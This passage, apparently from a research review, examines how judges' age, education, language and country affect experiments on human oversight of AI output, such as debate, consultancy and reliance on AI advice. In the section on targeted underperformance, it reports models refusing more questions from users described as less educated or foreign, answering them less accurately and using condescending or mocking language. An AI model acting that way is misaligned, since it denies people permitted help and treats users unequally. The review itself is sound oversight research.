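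Mainstream judges agreed with the consultant in the end in 78% of sessions and sceptical judges in 67%. The gap was widest when the consultant argued against a correct first verdict. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of their 76 such sessions and sceptical judges in 60.9% of their 64. Sceptics may have been less willing to trust a confident adviser with citations, although the experiment did not measure trust.

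A tendency to follow the consultant lowers judges' accuracy in an experiment where it is wrong half the time, but could be an advantage at work, where an everyday AI assistant may be right much more often. Mainstream judges were right 86% of the time when the consultant was right and 29% when it was wrong. For sceptical judges, the figures were 82% and 47%. If those rates stayed the same, mainstream judges would become the more accurate group once the consultant was right more than about 81% of the time.

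Judges' confidence was also poorly calibrated after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Their consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time.

Better judges and extra practice may explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. Every judge did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked only 51 of them, for their engagement and reasoning, to go on to debate. First verdicts were only slightly more accurate in the debate phase (63.2%) than in the consultancy phase (61.4%), so the chosen judges did not know much more about COVID-19. But careful reasoners may be better at using arguments once they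 see them, which first verdicts do not measure.

No one assigned people to hold mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, so the two groups may also have differed in politics, education or trust in institutions. Any of these traits could have affected the result. A researcher who matched a new sample to the target population on COVID-19 beliefs might therefore still get the wrong answer.

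## What age and education do to the judging of AI output

Prolific samples tend to have a higher share of graduates than the public, and some also skew younger. Either skew could distort an oversight result if age or education affects how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones.

A degree matters mainly because of the knowledge and skills that often come with it. A course in property law, unlike a degree in music, would have settled the question about the land deed. Numeracy helps when a model's argument depends on risks or percentages. Graduates have also usually practised reading long texts, which may help them follow a six-turn debate. But people can acquire all of these without a degree, and some graduates lack them.

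Age could affect how well people judge AI output in several ways at once. Younger judges may have used AI more and know its typical mistakes, or they may have grown used to accepting its answers. Older judges may read more slowly, which matters mostly under a time limit, but they may also have decades of experience in a job. Willingness to defer to a machine could rise or fall with age. Some of these effects may cancel out, so two age groups could be equally accurate on average for different reasons.

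Much of the evidence concerns reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Of the 22 experiments it reviewed, 20 used novices, so they provide little evidence of how professional knowledge affects over-reliance or under-reliance.

### Numeracy, logic and 192 Prolific members

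In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured judges' skills directly. In the first of their two experiments, 192 Prolific members in the United Kingdom each answered four two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose them so that the model, when asked directly, answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. They told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it.

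Participants got 55% of the questions right on their own, barely better than guessing. With the model's help they got 71%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. The later conference paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), treats this as a preliminary experiment and reports the two halves separately. Participants who had not seen the opposing arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly below the model.

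Afterwards, everyone took four tests of reasoning.

| Test | Example of a task | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | Estimate how many of 1,000 lottery tickets win if each has a 1% chance | r = 0.25, p < .001 |
| Syllogisms | Decide whether German Shepherds must be dogs, given that both have legs | r = 0.15, p = .04 |
| Cognitive reflection | Name your position in a race after overtaking the runner in second place | Not significant (p = .37) |
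| Logic puzzle | Put the moves in a grid-based video game in the right order | Not significant (p = .36) |

A correlation of 0.25 means numeracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. The true link could be stronger, because four questions measure a judge's numeracy poorly. If every judge had a 71% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. But the correlation may also reflect effort, since a participant who rushed would do badly on both the questions and the test.

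In the fuller statistical models, neither numeracy nor cognitive reflection significantly predicted any outcome, including how far participants moved towards the AI model's answer. Adding numeracy and syllogism scores to simpler models gave the same result. The evidence on accuracy is weak because the fuller models for that outcome failed to converge, meaning the software could not find a stable solution. With 192 people, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so it could easily have missed weaker correlations.

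These models also don't test whether numeracy is an effect modifier, which would require comparing the benefit of seeing both arguments between more and less numerate judges. The experiment suggests that a more numerate sample would score slightly higher, but it doesn't show whether the difference between protocols would change.

Recchia and colleagues had planned to exclude people with professional experience of medicine or law, and to recruit only people who had already taken a reasoning test. Too many people dropped out after that test, so the researchers admitted any British member with a 97% approval rate and a desktop or laptop computer. A few judges may therefore have had medical or legal expertise.

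### Knowing the answer already

Subject knowledge may explain part of the success of the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, judges sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such pattern on the reading-comprehension questions.

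The message counts suggest that judges answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Judges can outscore the model this way without catching its mistakes through careful questioning. The counts do not prove that judges did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer chats and more errors. If they did, the benefit depended on judges knowing answers that the model got wrong. It would then be larger for better-educated judges and would shrink for everyone as models answered more questions correctly.

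### Freelancers with twenty minutes to check

For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. All had completed a small version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher had found them prompt, committed and cooperative. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

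The list did not help participants, who got 73% right with it and 74% without it. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so they could have missed a benefit of a point or two. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

This sample was highly educated and fairly young. Of the 107 people who reported their education, 88 (82%) had a degree, including 48 with a postgraduate degree. Of the 81 who reported their age, 64 (79%) were under 40 and eight were 50 or older, while another 35 did not give an age. These figures include ten extra people who worked without AI. At least one participant passed the work to somebody else, so the survey answers may not always describe the person who did the judging.

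Despite their education, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. One, faced with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They caution that the bias might be weaker with expert judges. The experiment cannot show whether people without degrees would have been more susceptible, because the published analysis does not compare education levels or age groups.

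It does include professional experience in medicine or law, having learned a constructed language, and native-level English. None of these significantly predicted how much probability participants gave to the correct answer (p ≥ 0.26), although native-level English did in an exploratory analysis of the second wave. The study could have detected only large advantages from expertise. Only three people had learned a constructed language, ten had legal experience and 16 had medical experience. Medical training would help mainly with the surgery questions, which made up a quarter of the total, so a 12-point advantage on them would raise a person's overall accuracy by only 3 points. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores suggests that the medical group would have needed an advantage of about 15 points on surgery for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

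The spread of scores may be more informative than these tests. Among participants who saw GPT-4's answers, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points. Luck alone would produce about 6 points if everyone had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right. The ten people who worked without AI averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than 98% of them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the model's answer may have moved the accuracy of both good and bad judges closer to the model's. If so, age and schooling could strongly affect unaided judgement but have almost no effect once everyone has seen the same answer.

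Both models date from 2023, which limits how far the results apply to current systems. In the first experiment, participants found the right answer 72 times when GPT-3.5's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the correct answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and defend them more consistently, which would make skill at spotting contradictions less useful. Subject knowledge might then matter more, or the mistakes might be too hard to spot even for people who have it.

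### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The largest test of age and education measured whether people changed their minds after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, with nationally representative samples in seven and urban samples in China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct.

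More educated people switched slightly more often. After AI advice, the switching rate rose by 0.7 percentage points with each step on a six-level education scale, or 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. It rose almost as much after human advice, by 0.5 points per step, so education may affect general willingness to reconsider more than trust in machines. The study could detect differences this small because it included almost 40,000 decisions after AI advice.

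Age made very little difference. Older people switched less often after AI advice, but by less than 0.05 percentage points per year of age, or under 2.5 points between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. The effect was statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a tiny effect can be. Participants were 18 to 93 years old, so a lack of older people does not explain the small estimate.

*Algorithm, expert, or both?* reports a much larger age effect in a different task. The likelihood of relying on AI advice fell by 0.36 percentage points per year of age (p = .017), which would be 18 points over the same 50 years. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a 100-point scale, also lowered the likelihood of a change by 0.49 percentage points. The difference between the two studies suggests that the size of the age effect depends on the task or the sample.

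Neither result shows that older people are better or worse overseers, because the estimates combine switches after correct advice, which fix mistakes, with switches after wrong advice, which create them. A group that switches less often could be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice.

Horowitz and Kahn combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and knowledge of how it works into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them cautious. The estimate for the highest scores is less certain because few people scored that high, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

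The survey also took place in 2022, when using AI did not yet mean chatting with it every week. If the curve still holds, platform members who use ChatGPT weekly could be more or less deferential than the public, depending on how much they understand about its mistakes. A researcher could not determine which from frequency of use alone.

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), a smaller study of students using a chatbot, found no significant link between over-reliance and students' AI literacy, programming literacy, prior trust in AI or enjoyment of thinking. Several of these measures correlated with appropriate reliance. The reported statistics imply about 50 students. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.25, like the one between numeracy and accuracy, only about 40% of the time, so its null results do not rule out moderate effects.

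### Alike in age and schooling, different as judges

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel who do this work to perform the task differently. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had an average age of about 22.

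The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5% of cases compared with 11.6%. The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is still lower. Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to how often the public switched.

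Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated. The cadets knew more about AI, but they also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. In the nine-country survey, each extra correct answer in the five practice rounds was associated with 1.1 points less switching after AI advice. At that rate, the cadets' better practice scores would explain only about 1.4 points of the gap, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years later, were all at an American academy and were mostly men. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of their training, but it shows that two groups matched on age and university attendance can respond very differently to advice.

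Knowledge of the work may have a similar effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific members on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label and the label was wrong, tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and Prolific members 75.5%. Prolific members also over-relied more when the AI highlighted parts of the text, with or without written reasoning. The groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning or when they worked without AI.

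That last result may mean that tutors were better at resisting bad suggestions but not much better at the task. But the label comparison had only about an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference. If the other comparisons were similarly precise, a gap as large as the 9.5 points found with labels could have gone undetected. Even the tutors followed most of the wrong labels.

An experiment with radiologists comes closer to separating experience from formal education, because they all had medical training. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

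| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a test using only correct advice would have shown almost no effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still wrong more often than right. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about nine people, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The most experienced radiologists were probably also older, and a researcher who recorded only their ages might have attributed to age an advantage that came from practice.

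Self-rated expertise is a poor substitute for this kind of experience. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, it did not consistently protect people against rhetoric.

### How many judges a test of age or education needs

Most oversight experiments are too small to show whether a protocol works differently for graduates and non-graduates. The Prolific sample in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisers, is fairly balanced by platform standards. Of its 121 participants, 63 said they had at least a bachelor's degree and 57 said they did not. The most common age group was 35 to 44. Twenty-eight participants were 55 or older, but only eight of them were 65 or older.

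Suppose a debate study recruited the same people, took one verdict from each and found that about 70% were right. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between graduates and others only if the difference were at least 23 percentage points. To test whether debate's advantage over consultancy depends on education, the researchers would have to split each group between the two protocols. That advantage would then have to differ by about 47 points between graduates and others for the same chance of detection.

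A study with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates would need about 10,500 judges, each giving one verdict, to detect a 5-point difference in the protocol effect between the two groups. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 2,600. More verdicts per judge would reduce these numbers, though not in proportion.

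## What language and country do to the judging of AI output

Researchers often exclude people by language on purpose, whereas platform samples are young or highly educated mainly because of who joins and takes part. There is a good reason to exclude by language, since a judge who cannot follow a debate reveals little about whether debate works. But many overseers work in a second language, and others check output that is not in English. If a study admitted only native speakers, reweighting cannot correct for the absence of second-language speakers, because the study has no data from them.

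### Three ways to screen for English

Self-reported fluency is the least strict of the common language screeners. Liu and colleagues used it for their detective debates, and their participants lived in 35 countries. It admits people who learned English later in life, but it depends on accurate self-assessment, and platform members have a reason to overstate their English because doing so opens more studies to them.

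Carro and colleagues admitted only Prolific members whose first language was English. This keeps differences between first- and second-language reading out of the results, but it also excludes fluent second-language speakers, such as an engineer in Amsterdam who has worked in English for twenty years. The screener ruled out most people in Argentina, where much of the research team works at universities.

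In one experiment, debate raised native speakers' accuracy in judging claims about science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks, because judges in the other conditions started at 50% to 52%, and a group that starts low by chance tends to move back towards 50% when it answers again.

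*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) studied how well GPT-4o-mini could change the opinions of 33 Prolific members. Participants had to have English as their primary language and, to enforce that rule more strictly, live in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. A platform can check where members live more easily than which language they grew up with, so the country list may catch some false claims about language. It also excludes lifelong English speakers in Ireland or South Africa.

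Participants living in one of the five countries may still lack the local knowledge a task needs. Timm and colleagues used topics such as whether a $15 minimum wage would hurt small businesses and whether college athletes should receive salaries. A New Zealander passes the screener but may know little about either American debate.

A country filter can also change who passes a fluency screener. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) required participants in *Label Over Logic* to be fluent in English and live in the United States. Of the 505 people in the final sample, 496 were native speakers, and eight of the other nine rated their English as fully professional or bilingual. The detective debates had no such country filter, and the residence list used by Timm and colleagues would have removed roughly 70% of the debate participants.

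| Screener | What it protects | Whom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported fluency | Basic comprehension, if people assess themselves accurately | People who say they are not fluent |
| English as first or primary language | The comparison from differences between first- and second-language reading | Second-language speakers, including those who use English at work every day |
| Residence in a short list of countries | The language rule from some false claims | Everyone living elsewhere, including native speakers |

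Researchers can also test language skills directly. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, needed people to rate how certain various phrases sound. For each language, they asked 15 Prolific members who reported advanced proficiency to rate 15 model responses. The researchers kept the six people whose ratings came closest to their own, then chose three of the six based on how long they had taken. Candidates for Mandarin also had to write a simple sentence by hand in Chinese characters, because bot submissions were especially common in that language.

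A test like this measures a skill the task requires, unlike a question about fluency. But choosing people who agree with the researchers may exclude competent speakers who interpret the phrases differently. A study of how people interpret an AI system's wording should measure those differences too.

### What an English-only study merges

Readers may apply an English-only result to three different people: a British caseworker checking an English answer, a Polish developer checking it in a second language, and a Japanese official checking an answer in Japanese. A study limited to native speakers includes only people like the caseworker. A study that screens for fluency may include people like the developer, but readers cannot tell how well those participants did unless the study reports results by first language. Neither kind of study provides evidence about judging in Japanese.

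A limited search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no debate or sandwiching experiment in a language other than English, and no study that measured how well second-language readers catch mistakes in AI output. The German workshops on AI marking described earlier studied oversight in another language, but they did not compare languages.

Recchia and colleagues had mixed findings on native-level English. Their participants were English-speaking freelancers with about 20 minutes per question, so the findings are weak evidence about less fluent readers under time pressure.

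Time pressure could matter a great deal. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were at most about 600 words long, with each side taking three turns of up to 100 words. Suppose a native speaker reads 240 words a minute and a second-language reader 160, and both have three minutes, the limit Wen and colleagues set for checking answers about stories. The native speaker would finish a 600-word debate with half a minute to spare. The second-language reader would get through 480 words and miss the final turn and part of the one before.

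That second-language reader would finish a consultancy with 300 words from one side in less than two minutes. The time limit would therefore reduce accuracy in debate but not in consultancy, shrinking debate's advantage for second-language readers. Reading speed would be an effect modifier even if the two readers reasoned equally well. Removing the limit would help, but slower readers would earn less per hour from a flat fee and might start to skim.

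### When the judge has to write

In the detective debates, everyone assigned to the same debate read the same text. In a chat or a consultancy, judges also write questions, and their English may affect the answers they get.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with simulated users. They took Chinese prompts from real conversations with AI systems and had a model translate each one into several English versions, ranging from very poor to excellent in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 openly available models, and another model rated the answers on a five-point scale.

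The models did not usually copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary received answers with the same weaknesses. For each aspect of writing kept in the analysis, one step up the four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so moving from the bottom to the top on a single aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

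These figures are rough, because the rating model's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average human score on a sample of 100 answers. The tasks involved writing and editing, such as drafting messages, summaries and fiction, so lower quality does not necessarily mean more false statements. Zhou and colleagues also examined only the first answer, whereas a judge can ask again. But every extra question takes time, and a consultancy usually has a fixed number of rounds. A less fluent judge could therefore reach a verdict with poorer information than a native speaker under the same protocol.

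Models' answers may also depend on information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short invented user biography before each multiple-choice question and kept the questions the same across biographies. One biography described an astrophysicist from Mumbai and another described a man with little schooling from a Russian village. Both were written in imperfect English. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

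On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were significantly less accurate for users described as non-native speakers than when given no user biography. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from highly educated foreign users and 3.6% without a biography. It refused to tell a user described as a Russian villager which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered the same question without a biography.

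The tone changed too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. Even some correct answers imitated the user's English, as when Claude told the villager "Bar graph is right answer". A judge might trust that reply less than the same answer in ordinary English.

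Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The models are also more than two years old. Most oversight experiments would not trigger this behaviour, because they give the model no personal details about the judge. At work, an assistant that stores earlier conversations may have information about where its user comes from and how they write. An experiment that uses a fresh session would miss any difference this makes.

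### Confident wording in four languages

People often rely on how certain an answer sounds to judge it. Rathi and colleagues tested whether this reliance differs between languages. They recruited 45 bilingual Prolific members for each of three language pairs: English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. All reported at least advanced proficiency.

Each person saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, 30 in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question was the beginning of an AI system's response, such as "I think it's..." or "It is definitely...", without the answer. Participants chose between using the response and looking the answer up later. Because they could not assess the answer, their choices depended heavily on the wording.

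In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o answer exam questions in each language and say how certain it was. They measured how often its strongly worded answers were wrong and multiplied this by how often people relied on strong wording. They call the product the overreliance risk.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
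|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times the risk in English. The model's rate of confident mistakes was 1.32 times as high in Japanese, and people's reliance was 1.19 times as high, so studying only the participants would have missed the larger part of the difference, which came from the model.

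Multiplying the two rates means assuming that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That is reasonable for the geography task, where they saw no answer. An overseer who can spot some mistakes would rely on fewer wrong answers, so the true risk would be lower. The two rates also come from different questions, trivia for the people and exam questions for the model.

The French result shows why it matters that the same people answered in both languages. The English figure of 66% averages all three groups of bilinguals, which makes French speakers look 12 points more cautious. But when Rathi and colleagues compared each person's choices in the two languages, they found that people responded to French expressions of certainty much as they did to English ones. The French group may have been more cautious in both languages. In a study that compared French people reading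 French with Americans reading English, that caution could have looked like an effect of language.

The same people relied on answers more in Japanese than in English, whether the wording was strong, moderate or weak. This may be a sensible reading of the language. Linguists have found that Japanese speakers often use expressions meaning "I think" or "maybe", and 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Japanese were weak ones. If hedging is routine, it is a poor warning that an answer may be wrong. If designers add hedges to keep overseers alert but test them only in English, the hedges may do little in Japanese.

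The study's published results do not separate people whose first language was English from those who learned it later, so they do not isolate the effect of reading in a second language. The raters treated "It must be X" as strong and "It should be X" as moderate, a distinction that an advanced learner could easily miss. Second-language judges who missed it in an English debate would be less able to tell a cautious debater from a confident one.

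People who judge output in their own language rather than in English may also be checking less accurate answers. GPT-4o answered 81% of the exam questions correctly in English, but only 76% to 78% in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Some of the gap may come from the machine translation of the questions, although people had checked the Japanese ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

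A less accurate AI debater with a weaker command of the language could make debate harder to judge by explaining the correct answer badly, or easier to judge by defending the wrong answer less persuasively. An experiment conducted in English cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Country apart from language

People who read English equally well can still differ by country, most obviously in what they know. The land-deed question in the sandwiching experiment depends on the categories of English and American property law, so a German lawyer might do no better on it than someone with no legal training. The Japanese version of the exam questions that Rathi and colleagues used leaves out American history, American foreign policy, and government and politics. Researchers who move an oversight experiment abroad may have to replace some of its questions as well as translate the rest, and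 then the results are no longer directly comparable with the original ones.

A model's accuracy may also vary with the user's country. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted real online biographies of doctoral students, changing the names, institutions and countries. On TruthfulQA, Claude answered 78.2% of questions correctly without a biography, 81% to 82% with a Chinese student's, 79% to 81% with an American's and 72% to 76% with an Iranian's. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences between countries.

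The gap was much larger when the biographies described people with little education. In one set, which used SciQ, Claude answered 94.8% of questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian and 94.1% for a highly educated American, but 69.3% for a less educated Iranian and 91.7% for a less educated American. GPT-4 stayed between 95% and 97% for all four. The effect of country depended on both education and the model. Country and language were partly mixed even in the doctoral students' biographies, because the researchers kept the original grammar, and the published Iranian example contains a small mistake.

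Surveys of trust in AI measure an attitude, so they are not enough to predict which countries' overseers would miss the most mistakes. Overseers who trust an AI system will do well if it is usually right, so an experiment has to include bad output to show whether trust causes errors.

The fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues measured both. Each participant rated 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as treating a tradition's age as proof that it is right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the comments came from a human, an AI system or a mixture of the two, or to be told nothing. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

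| What participants were told | Trust in the commenter | Logical accuracy of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.69 | 3.35 |
| Written by AI | 2.93 | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.83 | 2.40 |

Both scales run from 1 to 5, and lower ratings for the flawed comments are better. People who thought a human had written the comments trusted the commenter more and were worse at noticing bad reasoning. The label did not affect the logic ratings of comments without a fallacy, so a test that used only those comments would have shown a difference in trust but not in judgement.

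All the participants lived in the United States. In a country where people trust AI systems as much as they trust each other, the AI label might make them less alert to fallacies, as the human label did here. A trust survey alone could not confirm this guess. Researchers would also need to test whether people there notice the fallacies.

The nine-country aircraft survey by Horowitz and Kahn measured behaviour rather than trust, but a difference in switching rates between countries, like one between age groups, would not show who judges better. If participants in each country read the survey in their own language, the difference could also come from the wording.

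To separate country from language, researchers could compare native English speakers in, say, the United Kingdom and South Africa. They could also give bilingual people in one country the same task in both languages, as Rathi and colleagues did with their participants. Existing samples are too small for the comparison between countries. The detective debates had 50 participants in the United Kingdom and 44 in Egypt, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between the two groups only if it were at least about 29 percentage points. Testing whether debate's advantage over consultancy differs between two countries would take far more judges, as would testing whether it differs between graduates and non-graduates.

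## Whose judgement counts as the human standard

When a task has an answer key, a skewed sample of participants can misstate how often people are right, but it cannot change which answer is correct. Many judgements about AI output have no answer key. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice.

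A developer deciding which reply is better has to adopt somebody's judgement as the human standard, meaning the judgement that a study or training process treats as correct or as the level to match. The people in the sample then help decide what counts as right. This can happen when researchers compare a model with a "human baseline", treat a majority vote as the correct label, or use people's preferences to train or rank models.

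### Human baselines

A human baseline is people's score on a task that a model also attempts. A model that identified 65% of the practice aircraft in Kahn and colleagues' study would have scored higher than the young members of the public but not the military cadets.

A single person can also change a human baseline that is based on few people. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, a model that scored 60% would be above "human level" if the researchers left out the top scorer, as they did, but below it if they included that person. Both tasks had an answer key, so the model's score would stay the same whoever took part. Only the claim about people would be wrong, and researchers can largely fix it by stating which people they tested.

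### Majority labels

When an item has no answer key, researchers often ask several people to label it and treat the most common label as correct. Suppose 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates consider a conversation with a chatbot unsafe. In a sample with 80% graduates, 54% of people would call it unsafe, so the majority label would be "unsafe". In a population with 35% graduates, only 40.5% would call it unsafe, so the label would be "safe". A model trained on the sample's label would learn to classify the conversation as unsafe, although most of the population disagrees.

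*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared a crowd's majority labels with those of experts on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Raters in the United States answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They had aimed for equal numbers in each age group, but 49 of the remaining 104 raters were from Generation Z and only 27 were from Generation X or older.

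In-house safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations. One expert gave each label and five others checked it. The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who switched from the experts' labels to the crowd's would therefore reclassify about 105 conversations from unsafe to safe.

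A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. A conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe gets the same label as one that 2% consider unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues published the individual ratings with each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity, so other researchers can combine the votes differently. They caution that sincere disagreement is still hard to separate from mistakes.

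### Preferences across age groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest study of how preferences between models vary with age. It introduced a ranking called HUMAINE, based on 23,404 Prolific members in the United Kingdom and the United States. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to demographically selected samples and so has an interest in showing that demographics matter.

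Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two unnamed models at once for at least three turns, sending both the same messages. The participant then chose a winner or declared a tie on five questions: how well the models did the task, how they communicated, how smoothly the conversation went, how trustworthy and safe they seemed, and which was better overall. A typical session took about 15 minutes. The study compared 28 models and recruited participants from 22 groups defined by country combined with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

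The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with the formulas

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ Z, P(tie) = ν ÷ Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) ÷ Z,

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν. Here η is model A's advantage over model B for a particular participant, and ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. The advantage consists of a general difference in quality plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. To produce the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged those adjustments using each group's share in census data, a form of post-stratification.

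Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. The order of the other models depended on who was judging, and age mattered most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, up or down, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Younger and older Americans ranked different models first. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people and came first among them in both countries.

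Ranks can exaggerate differences in preference. If ν is 0.22 and η is 0.1 for younger people and −0.1 for older people, the younger group chooses A about 50% of the time and B about 41%, while the older group does the reverse. The groups favor different models, but many people in each group prefer the model their group ranks lower. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some could have moved several places by chance.

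The age difference may partly reflect what people talked about. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found that older people discussed elections and travel with chatbots more often than younger people did, and that model rankings varied with the kind of conversation. HUMAINE participants chose their own topics, so Magistral Medium might have done worse with older people because they asked for different things than younger people did. The reason may not matter to a developer choosing a model for older users, but a researcher who wants to know whether older people judge the same answer differently would have to give both groups the same conversations.

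The sample was not recruited or weighted by education, although Petrova and colleagues suggest doing so in future. If it contained as many graduates as other Prolific samples, the ranking may give too much weight to graduates' preferences even after census weighting. It is also unclear how much of the age effect would remain among people with similar schooling.

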